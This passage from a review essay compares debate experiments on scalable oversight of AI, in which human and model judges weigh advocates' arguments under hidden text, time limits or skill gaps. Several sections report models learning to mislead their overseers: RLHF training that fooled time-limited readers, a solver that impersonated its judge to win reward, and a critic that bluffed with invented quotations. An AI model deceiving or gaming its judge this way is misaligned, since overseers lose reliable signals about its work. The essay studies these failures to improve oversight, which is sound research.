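Even when the right answer is among the options, a debater has to know the evidence and have enough space to present it. Trials have similar problems, and critics of the adversarial system point to lawyers of unequal skill and prosecutors with more money and better access to evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest using the same model on both sides to equalize skill. They consider the inquisitorial alternative less promising for AI because a model acting as a neutral magistrate would have to be trained to seek the truth, and how to do that is the original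 problem.

### A few checks against the text

In one small experiment with Meta's Llama models, a judge that couldn't see the text did worse, surprisingly, when it was given a few chances to check the text.

The texts were three page-long descriptions of invented continents, with their politics and history. For each of 106 questions, such as whether a blockade strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to another's, two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated a right answer and a plausible wrong one for three rounds. Each question got three debates, which makes 318. The judge read the transcript but not the description. It could ask a further copy of the model whether the description supported a particular statement from the debate, and the copy would reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won:

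| Checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 8-billion-parameter judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Going from no checks to one raised the larger judge's wrong judgments from 6 to 28, too big a change to be noise. The smaller judge's increase from 18.6% to 21.4% could well be noise, but its increase to 26.1% probably isn't. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. A judge that was wrong 1.9% of the time would get all 39 right about half the time, so this result doesn't show that 20 checks are better than none.

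Some debates went wrong only when the judge could check statements. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, it had checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater and been told that it was false. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government paid and didn't mention a dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed", but it was "no". A person skimming the text would have seen the sentence about the payment and probably not held the extra words against the debater.

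In about 80% of its failures, the smaller judge instead checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as a reason to believe that debater's answer. This is the same mistake as counting the line about displeased masters as evidence for bounty hunters. A statement that either side is equally likely to make shouldn't change the judge's mind, however thoroughly it has been verified.

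These results may be weak evidence about harder cases. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without checks, so checks could barely raise its accuracy but could lower it a lot. The experiment also lacks a reported floor for either judge. Still, a few checks are a poor substitute for even a short look at the text. Judges in this design can base their checks only on what the advocates have said, and they get one word back, while a skimming judge can look at anything and sees the surrounding sentences.

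### Judges with and without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tests whether a more capable judge can make up for not seeing the source text when there is no debate and so no advocate to supply evidence. The judges check other models' writing for errors, with or without the source that the writing should agree with. Two of the judges are Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the third is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17.

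A judge may need to see the source text to catch an error. In one example, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and a system that had retrieved three passages replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The answer was cautious and well written, so nothing in it revealed the error.

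The results below are for 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, so guessing gets 50%.

| | Balanced accuracy across the three judges |
|---|---|
| Claim only | 56.5% to 58.7% |
| Claim and document | 77.5% to 79.5% |

Seeing the document made a difference of about 20 points, while the choice of judge made a difference of about 2. On a second set, of answers in which people had marked the errors, the best judge without the source scored lower than the worst judge with it (0.217 against 0.336 on F1, which combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its complaints that are correct). Kumar and colleagues caution that three judges make a narrow range, and that the plateau doesn't prove a stronger judge couldn't do better.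 But the explanation probably holds more widely, because if the same answer would be right given one source and wrong given another, nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it is right.

The two Llama judges, by contrast, differed widely when they had a debate to read and no checks (1.9% wrong against 18.6%). The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but a more capable judge seems to gain little from its ability until it has evidence to reason about. Hiding the text therefore seems to keep judges' accuracy without help low even as they improve, which is useful for experiments, as long as the judge hasn't memorised the text.

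Wrong evidence can be worse than none. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source that belonged to a different question, it found 76% of the real errors, up from 61% with no source, but only because it raised more complaints overall. Its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right source, it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer.

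The judge also did nearly as well with a small part of the right source. In a test on 166 answers, a judge that saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% for a judge that saw the whole source. It raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 against 3.36 per error-free answer. Selecting sentences by closeness to the claim is a third way to choose evidence, besides leaving it to the judge or the advocates, and nobody with a stake in the verdict makes the selection. It probably works best when the evidence resembles the claim, which may be why the retrieval-based models of 2021 did poorly on QuALITY.

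Giving a judge the whole source doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. On summaries of long documents, adding the document raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%, and Kumar and colleagues think the judge couldn't make use of a text that long. When the judge was asked to restate the document before judging, accuracy fell to 66.5%.

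## What the two designs found on the same stories

Written arguments did not help judges who had 90 seconds or five minutes with a QuALITY story, but debates raised accuracy to 84% and 88% among judges who never saw the story. The studies differ in too many other ways to conclude that debate works when judges lack information and fails when they lack time.

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate helped in their experiment but not in the earlier ones. Their debates had no fixed end, their judges could question the debaters, and the gap between judge and debaters was larger. Later experiments allow a rough test of each.

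### Open-ended debates

A debater who knows which speech is the last can lie in it without being answered. If the judge can always ask for another round, any claim may be challenged. Michael and colleagues think this may have made their debaters more honest and given judges more reason to trust claims that went unrefuted.

Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds, and human judges still reached 88% accuracy. Their model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weakest of them, GPT-3.5-Turbo, got clearly worse as debates went on. So debate can work with a fixed number of rounds, at least when the debaters are language models. Human debaters who earn a bonus for every judge they fool may be quicker to exploit a known last turn.

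Letting the judge decide when to stop also had a drawback. In a third of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round or right after switching sides, before anyone could reply to the reasoning behind the switch. Requiring one more round in those cases would probably have raised accuracy.

### Questions from the judge

Questions didn't make people more accurate in Khan and colleagues' debates, and they made model judges slightly worse.

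Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions because, in a pilot without them, judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up, and debaters kept arguing the same point because they couldn't tell whether they had already won it. Those debates also tended to end too early, since the honest debater overestimated how convincing the case looked to someone who hadn't read the story. But the pilot also let debaters decide when to stop, so it differed from the final design in two ways, and Michael and colleagues give no accuracy figures for it. Questions probably make debates easier to follow, but there is little evidence that they explain the opposite results.

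### A larger gap

The last suggestion is that snippets and arguments are of little use to a judge who can skim, because skimming already provides much of what they could offer. The baseline accuracies support this only modestly. People got 60% from the question and two answers alone, and between 62.5% and 70.2% with 90 seconds of reading. If careful readers get about 93%, judges in the timed study still had more than 20 points left to gain. Bowman and colleagues' participants also had a time limit, and a chatbot still raised their accuracy by 28 points.

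A different version of this explanation is that judges who have the text may pay little attention to the arguments, however much they could learn from them, because they prefer to look for themselves. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, the median judge spent only three seconds longer when given two arguments as well as snippets. That fits, although the judges could equally have been in a hurry. Inattention is a less convincing explanation in the two-turn study, where judges had up to five minutes.

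### What each study compared

The titles of these papers make the results look more opposed than they are. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help judges who already have quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues asked whether two advocates are better than one. Here is how often judges were right in each condition:

| | Single-turn, 90 seconds with the text | Two-turn, 5 minutes with the text | Michael and colleagues, text hidden | Khan and colleagues, people, text hidden | Khan and colleagues, model judge, text hidden |
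|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 68.0% | not tested | not tested | 60% | 48% |
| Quotations from both sides | 73.3% | 79% | not tested | not tested | better than with arguments |
| Quotations and arguments from both sides | 71.7% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| One advocate | not tested | not tested | 74% | 78% | 54% |

(The single-turn column covers the questions whose wrong option met both selection tests. The two-turn column shows first judgments under the looser abstention rule. It counts an abstention as half right, as a coin flip would be, to put those judges on the same scale as judges who had to choose.)

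The only comparison the two designs share is between the second and third rows, and their results agree. Adding arguments to quotations lowered accuracy slightly for people with limited time, and also lowered it for a model that couldn't see the story. Nobody has tested quotations alone on people without the text. These people might use arguments better than the model did, since quotations from pages 2 and 14 may mean little until someone explains how they connect.

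No one has given time-limited judges a single consultant either. They might do badly when the consultant defends the wrong answer and quotes selectively, and then debate would look helpful with a time limit too. Perhaps both designs would have found that debate helps if they had compared it with consultancy, and neither would have if they had compared it with quotations.

### Judges, pay and questions

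In the table, hidden-text judges with debates got 84%, while judges who had arguments, snippets *and* the text got about 72% and 76%. Having the text can hurt a judge only by using up time, because the judge can ignore it. The amount of quotation was also similar, at about 970 characters per debate for Michael and colleagues and an average of no more than 1,200 per question in the single-turn study. Something else must account for much of the difference, and Michael and colleagues say that the absolute accuracies aren't comparable.

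One possible explanation is how long judges spent. Khan and colleagues report over a thousand hours of judging, an average of at least nine minutes per judgment if that total covers all 6,476 they collected. The median judge in the single-turn study took about one minute.

The pay in the single-turn study also rewarded speed. Workers got $0.15 per question and another $0.40 if they were right. A worker who spent 60 seconds per question and got 65% right would earn $24.60 an hour, compared with $18 for one who spent 90 seconds and got 75% right. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour, which gave them no such reason to hurry.

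The judges differed too. The 194 single-turn judges had passed a short reading test. The judges in the human debates also took turns as advocates, learned the right answer after every session, and met to discuss the debates that had gone wrong. The two best judges decided a total of 36 debates without a mistake. Trying to defend wrong answers probably makes a judge better at spotting them.

The incentives for advocates also differed. Parrish and colleagues paid single-turn writers $0.10 for each judge who chose their answer if it was right and $0.50 if it was wrong. In the two-turn study, the bonuses were $0.20 and $0.75. Paying more for wrong answers made sense because they are harder to defend, but it also gave writers a reason to put more effort into misleading arguments. In the hidden-text debates, both debaters had the same scoring rule.

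Finally, Michael and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly. Parrish and colleagues removed questions QuALITY's readers had marked as ambiguous, but some arguable ones remained, such as those about a story's mood. If one question in five were a toss-up, a judge who got 84% on the rest would score only 77% overall (0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 50). That alone could account for most of the difference between the two-turn judges and the hidden-text judges, though the one in five is a guess.

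### The share of the gap closed

The best single number for comparing the kinds of help is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that each one closed, which Khan and colleagues call "performance gap recovered". The last column recalculates this share with a ceiling of 100% to show how much it depends on the estimated ceiling.

| Study and help | Floor | Result | Ceiling | Share closed | Share closed if the ceiling is 100% |
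|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, chatbot | 48.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 63% | 55% |
| Parrish and colleagues, snippets | 68.0% | 73.3% | 93.5% | 21% | 17% |
| Parrish and colleagues, snippets and arguments | 68.0% | 71.7% | 93.5% | 15% | 12% |
| Michael and colleagues, debate | 50% | 84% | 92.5% | 80% | 68% |
| Michael and colleagues, consultancy | 50% | 74% | 92.5% | 56% | 48% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate, people | 60% | 88% | 89% | 97% | 70% |
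| Khan and colleagues, consultancy, people | 60% | 78% | 89% | 62% | 45% |

Bowman and colleagues used four options and the others used two. That matters less than it might seem. Applying the correction for guessing among *n* options to the floor, the result and the ceiling gives

[(*na* − 1) − (*nf* − 1)] / [(*nc* − 1) − (*nf* − 1)] = (*a* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*),

so the share stays the same. What does matter is which options disappear. The two-option studies kept a tempting wrong answer and dropped the weaker ones. With four options, some of a chatbot's help may consist of ruling out answers that hardly anyone would defend.

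The ceilings are a bigger problem. The 93.5% comes from a majority vote on a mixture of easy and hard questions. The 92.5% comes from debaters' ratings. Debaters called the official answer arguable 10% of the time, and each of those ratings counted as half right. Michael and colleagues note that a reader who thinks the official answer is mistaken may still guess that it is the official one, so the true ceiling could be higher.

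The floors also mean different things. In Bowman and colleagues' study, people scored 48.6% after five minutes with the story, so the gain above that floor measures only what the chatbot adds to skimming. In the hidden-text studies, the gain includes everything the judge learns about the plot from the advocates, who are trying to win, whereas the chatbot was trying to help.

For these reasons, the 80% and 63% figures don't show that one design is better than the other. Comparisons within a study are safer. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points in both hidden-text experiments with people. The chatbot closed several times as much of the gap as the written arguments did, and no reasonable choice of ceiling would remove that difference.

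### The same judges without and with the text

The pilot of the two-turn study comes closest to a direct comparison. Parrish and colleagues had 32 judges answer each question three times. The judges first saw snippets, with or without arguments, but couldn't read the full story and had no time limit. They answered again after seeing the rebuttals, and a final time after getting up to five minutes with the story. Each judge therefore answered the same question first with the text hidden and then with limited time to read it.

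The paper and its appendix report only how long the judges took, not their accuracy. The better half of the judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the first answer, 56 on the second and 117 on the third. Parrish and colleagues must have measured accuracy, because they used the third answers to select judges for the main experiment and to pay the writers' bonuses.

Publishing the judges' accuracy before and after they saw the text would be an easy way to learn how much the text helped. If accuracy jumped, five minutes of skimming adds a lot to what advocates provide. If it barely moved, the two restrictions might be nearly interchangeable once judges have good quotations. The comparison would have to include all 32 judges, since picking the half who did best with the text would exaggerate its benefit. It also couldn't show how the judges would have done with the text and no arguments, because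 they had all spent a couple of minutes on the advocates' material before the text appeared.

### Training on one kind of judge and testing on another

Wen and colleagues connected the two designs differently. They trained a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. In one version, the training reward came from a reward model trained to imitate human judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected. Afterwards, 35 freelancers had three minutes with the story to decide whether the model's answers were right.

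After this training, the freelancers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model's accuracy hardly changed. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance on a two-option question, though Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as rejecting the answer, which adds some errors.

This was in effect a consultancy with a time limit, since a single advocate gave one argument and was right about half the time. Time-limited judges got 57% right with the untrained version and 41.5% with the trained one. Hidden-text judges with consultants got 74% and 78%. The hidden-text judges had certified quotes and could either question the consultant or read a model's questions to it, while Wen and colleagues' time-limited judges had to check the quotes themselves. The time-limited judges used nearly all of their three minutes, so carelessness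 isn't an obvious explanation for their lower accuracy.

One question asked whether creatures called the Belphins were robots or an alien race. The trained model wrongly chose the alien race and supported its answer with lines from the story about coming from beyond the stars. A freelancer accepted the answer because it provided "the evidence needed". Searching for those lines would only have confirmed that they were in the story. To catch the mistake, the freelancer would have had to find a different passage, which an opposing debater would have done.

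Wen and colleagues accurately describe the earlier judges as people who did their best without time constraints, but those judges never saw the stories. Neither did the reward model, which received only the question, the options, and the model's answer and argument. So the training rewarded arguments that sounded right to a judge who didn't have the story, while the test used judges who had the story but little time.

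Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that this setup produced much of the effect. The reward model had nothing to check an argument against, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotations and, in debates, an opponent's reply. The code also cut off the stories given to the model in training so early that 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable, so training could only make the model more convincing, not more accurate.

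Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with a newer model, the full story for both models, and a prompt that had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on access to the text.

The rerun covered only the version with a general reward model, trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. In the original study, that version's error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. The rerun did not include the version whose error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, and it did not repeat the human judging for either version. The original measurement that people got worse at judging these answers therefore still stands, but it is weak evidence about what ordinary training does.

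Wen and colleagues reply in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They cite the hidden-text debate experiments as precedent.

That substitution is questionable because a person with three minutes can search the story for a quotation and discover that the model made it up, which a reward model without the story can't do. In this experiment, many arguments that fooled the reward model also fooled people, so a few minutes with the text protected them less than one might expect. But there was no group of judges without the text, so it's impossible to tell how much protection it gave.

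### An experiment that crosses time with access

A cleaner test would use the same questions, judges, pay and debate transcripts throughout, and vary only time and access:

| | Short time limit | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Text available** | Parrish and colleagues' design | The ceiling |
| **Text hidden** | Untested | Michael and colleagues' design |

Testing the missing cell would separate the effects of the two restrictions. Judges in that cell would have, say, 90 seconds to read a debate about a story they can't see. In every cell, some judges would see the whole transcript and others only its quotations. If the arguments help whenever the story is hidden, even when time is short, then access to the story explains the opposite results. If they help only when judges have time to read them, the time limit explains the results. If they don't help in any cell, the results differed mostly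 because the studies used different baselines.

How many judgments would this take? To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Detecting a difference between 74% and 84% accuracy with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 256 judgments per group. Michael and colleagues had 96 consultancies and 154 debates. If the true difference is 10 points, an experiment of that size would reach significance a little less than half the time, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figure.

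Testing whether debate helps *more* under one restriction than under the other takes a larger sample, because the answer is a difference between two differences and includes noise from all four groups. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 74% to 84% when the text is hidden and leaves it at 74% when time is short. The bracket in the formula then has four terms instead of two, and each group needs about 560 judgments, for a total of over 2,200, compared with about 510 for the simple comparison. If the effect differs by only 5 points, the total is close to 9,000. Using both kinds of transcript in every cell of the table would double these numbers.

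The formula also assumes the judgments are independent. Khan and colleagues' main human experiment collected 953 judgments on only 47 questions, and twenty verdicts on one question provide less information than twenty verdicts on different ones. The problem may be mild, since Michael and colleagues found that verdicts on the same question varied about as much as verdicts in general. Using several hundred questions would still be wise. Each judge should work in every condition, so that differences in skill mostly cancel out, but see each story only once.

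All of this is feasible. The 10-point version needs about 2,200 judgments, which would take about 330 hours at nine minutes each. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments, and language models can now write the debates.

A smaller first step would be to take existing debate transcripts, remove everything except the certified quotes, and show them to new hidden-text judges. Khan and colleagues' debates without judge questions would suit this best, because the debaters weren't responding to a particular judge's doubts. About 500 judgments, half with the arguments and half without, would be enough to detect a 10-point effect of the arguments.

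## Judges who are weaker in skill, with nothing hidden

A judge with the whole text and no deadline can still accept a wrong answer. A small language model was asked how many pictures three people drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. It worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) reports that a judge model more than four times its size accepted this solution, though it only needed to redo one sum to find the error.

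A judge like this has a **skill gap**, which means that it lacks the reasoning or expertise the task requires, even with all the material and plenty of time. Researchers usually create one by having a weaker language model judge a stronger one. They can also recruit people who don't know the subject, or stop a capable model from reasoning step by step before it answers. (Models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, so a model that has to answer immediately can do much less.)

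Judges in these experiments often score far above chance without help, and the ceiling on their accuracy is harder to find. Experimenters can measure the ceiling for a hidden-text judge by giving it the story, but they have nothing similar to give a judge who lacks skill.

### The early trials

Khan and colleagues tried debate with equal information before they turned to hidden text, and it didn't work. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten existing question sets. On every set except TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the judge was less accurate than GPT-4 answering alone. GPT-4 already scored above 70% alone on these sets, so the researchers also tried GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which it scored below 40%. On GPQA, the debaters didn't know enough to argue well for the right answer.

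They also had a weaker model, Claude 2, judge debates between GPT-4 debaters. On MMLU, a broad exam in school and college subjects, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than without them. The researchers suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments. The weakness that creates a skill gap can also stop the judge from using the help. When the gap comes from hiding text instead, experimenters can use the best model available as the judge.

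Concessions by the debaters were another problem. It is hard to write a convincing proof of a false mathematical claim, and models trained to be honest often conceded when they had to defend one. A concession makes the judge look accurate without showing that debate works. Debaters conceded less often when arguing about a long story, which contains enough material to defend either answer.

Valentine, a co-author of that study, wrote in a forum discussion that the team had tried for only a few weeks, without training any models, and didn't consider these failures strong evidence against debate. When a model judges copies of itself, the debate mostly adds noise on questions the model can already answer, and on the others the debaters know no more than the judge. Valentine said it would be bad news for debate if GPT-5 debaters couldn't raise a GPT-4 judge's score on tasks where GPT-5 did much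 better alone.

### Hidden articles and closed questions

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two kinds of gap on a much larger scale. They used 128 two-option questions from each of nine question sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro played all the debaters and consultants, who had three rounds of up to 150 words each. The judges were four models of different strength, including Gemini 1.5 Pro.

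In three of the sets, the judge could not see an article that the advocates could read: QuALITY; a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages; and a version of GPQA in which the article was an expert's explanation of the answer. Five "closed" sets had no article, so judge and advocates saw the same material. These covered general knowledge (MMLU), misconceptions (TruthfulQA), hard science (the ordinary GPQA), school maths and formal logic. In the maths set, the judge chose between two short programs, only one of which gave the right result. The ninth set had questions about images, which everyone could see.

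Debate beat consultancy on both the hidden-article and the closed sets. But the comparison with the judge answering alone came out differently:

| Judge, weakest first | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
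| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

(GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equally good judges.)

The single gain on closed questions is weak evidence, because with four judges there is roughly a one in seven chance that at least one comparison reaches *p* = 0.037 by luck alone. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, consultancy was clearly the worst procedure, and debate did about as well as the judge answering alone.

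Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. They also suggest that developers mostly train and select models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for the models. If so, some training in judging might help, and human judges might do better than these models.

Every judge, even the weakest model, did best on the hidden-article questions when it read the article itself instead of two advocates' descriptions of it.

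On closed questions, the judge's reasoning seems to be the main weakness. The researchers read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen wrongly, 12 about logic and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The TruthfulQA failures had more varied causes, and in six of them the question was ambiguous. In hidden-text debates, by contrast, most wrong verdicts happened because the honest debater chose poor quotations.

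Stronger, more persuasive debater models led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when the article was hidden. This trend was also weaker on closed questions, perhaps because a judge who can see everything doesn't depend on what the debaters say.

### When the advocate picks its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also tested advocates that argue for the answer they would have given anyway, as a real assistant would. In these cases Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 88% of the hidden-article questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with images.

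With a single consultant, judges were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when the consultant was right. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected the wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

Accuracy can hide this difference. In a made-up example, an advocate is right on 84 of 100 questions. A judge who always agrees scores 84% and catches none of the 16 mistakes. A judge who accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half the wrong ones scores 83.6%, but catches eight. The second judge gives a much better training signal, because the first would reward every mistake.

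Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make the same objection to judge accuracy and propose a different measure, the agent score difference. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the advocate's answer when the advocate defends the right one, and *p*₂ the probability when it defends the wrong one. The measure is

log *p*₁ − log *p*₂.

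If the judge believes a truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything scores zero, however accurate the advocates are.

A newly proposed way to create a skill gap between advocates and judge is to give the advocates a tool that the judge lacks. In a demonstration on 100 school maths problems, the advocates could use a calculator, but the judge, a small model called GPT-4o-mini, could not. Debate had the best score. Consultancy did worse than a judge with no advocate, apparently because talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

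Giving only the advocates a calculator creates a gap in computation, since the judge has all the numbers and could in principle do the sums by hand. Giving only them a search engine would create a gap in knowledge, much like letting only them read the story. So tool access can simulate either kind of weakness. But school maths is probably too easy to show much effect from the calculator. A strong model rarely needs one for it, so most of the gap in this experiment likely came from using a weaker judge.

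### A critic who knows better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to the test Valentine had in mind. One model writes a solution, and a critic (another copy of the same model) argues that the solution is right or wrong. A weaker judge, who can see the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic, but the model still defends its own solution rather than an assigned one, which makes consultancy a fairer comparison than it was in the hidden-text experiments.

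The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. The researchers scored verdicts with macro-F1, an average of how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge who always agrees scores badly. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution for itself.

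| Debaters and judge | Task | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checks, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
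| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

A simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain in the first row to 7.3 points, so the exact sizes shouldn't be taken too seriously.

The capability gap doesn't explain which pairs benefited. In the first row, the debaters' solve rate is 8.5 points higher than the judge's, and debate helps a lot. In the fourth row, the gap is 8.7 points, and debate does almost nothing. Debate helped the three pairs in which the critic assessed solutions more accurately than the judge did from the solution alone. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally accurate.

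In the three successful pairs, the judge also checked the critic's objections, for example by trying the input that supposedly broke the program. In the other two, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise what each side had said. The researchers caution that with only five pairs this explanation is a hypothesis. The two conditions also held or failed together in every pair, so we can't tell from the data whether one of them would be enough.

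Where debate helped, it mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. They accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of these and rejected about as many right ones as before. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time.

In the successful pairs, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's own score, so the critic's opinion could replace the judge's as long as the critic is honest. These critics could agree with a solution whenever they thought it was right, and nobody had trained them to win. A judge is useful when the critic has something to gain by misleading it.

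### A judge with fifty words

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained critics to win in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their solver answers competition-style maths problems, and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, decides whether each answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of eight verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, a critic (the same model in a different role) attacks the solution before the judge decides, and is rewarded with the remaining share.

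Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge accepted more and more answers while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Debate raised the peak only from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers, roughly the best any judge could achieve, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two-point gain, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

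One of their experiments is the closest equivalent of a time limit for a model judge. The researchers switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and kept its replies under fifty words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. This judge was easier to fool than the normal one. It was easiest to fool when it saw only the solution, harder when it also saw a critique, and hardest when the solver could reply to the critique. With the reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it did under the normal judge with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra round.

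The fifty-word judge processed everything it was given, unlike a person with five minutes to skim a story, so only its computation was limited.

The result seems to conflict with the 2024 experiments, in which asking judges to reason step by step either lowered their accuracy or didn't change it. Kenton's team guessed that weak judges who reasoned for themselves ignored better reasoning from the debaters. But the 2024 judges were older models, and the debaters had not been trained to fool them. Reasoning may matter more when debaters have had that training.

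The critic's learned behaviour was less encouraging. Against the fifty-word judge, it mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, accused the solver of misreading the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. It did much the same when the solver could reply. Despite this, the solver's maths improved.

The researchers also had to limit critiques and rebuttals to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers think a critic trained this way will learn to exploit the judge unless something prevents it. But a tight limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

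It is unclear whether the judge's own skill or the gap between judge and model matters more for how badly training fools the judge. Wang trained small models on school maths with twelve pairings of model and judge, and no debate. In one pairing, the judge had about six times as many parameters as the model, and in another about five times. The model fooled the first judge 3.5 times sooner, which is the opposite of what the size of the gap would predict. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start also tended to be fooled less badly in the end (a rank correlation of −0.69). Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one of these judges was smaller than its model. Still, experimenters should report how good their judge is as well as how far it lags behind the model.

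### People who don't know the subject

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested people as well as models. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten topics such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. In one pair, the supercomputer Frontier is either the first public machine to do a billion billion calculations per second or a much slower step toward such a machine. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three rounds. Each participant judged one debate or consultancy, choosing a statement before and after it.

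People were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards (*p* = 0.028). With a single consultant, accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

This is decent evidence that debate moved people in the right direction, but the debate group started unusually low. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 at the end. The margin of error for a group that size is about 10 points either way, so 57.6% is not clearly better than chance or than the 48.8% after consultancy. Pooling several people's verdicts helped, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time after debate.

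Most model judges started much higher and gained little. These are the results for judges without any special instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

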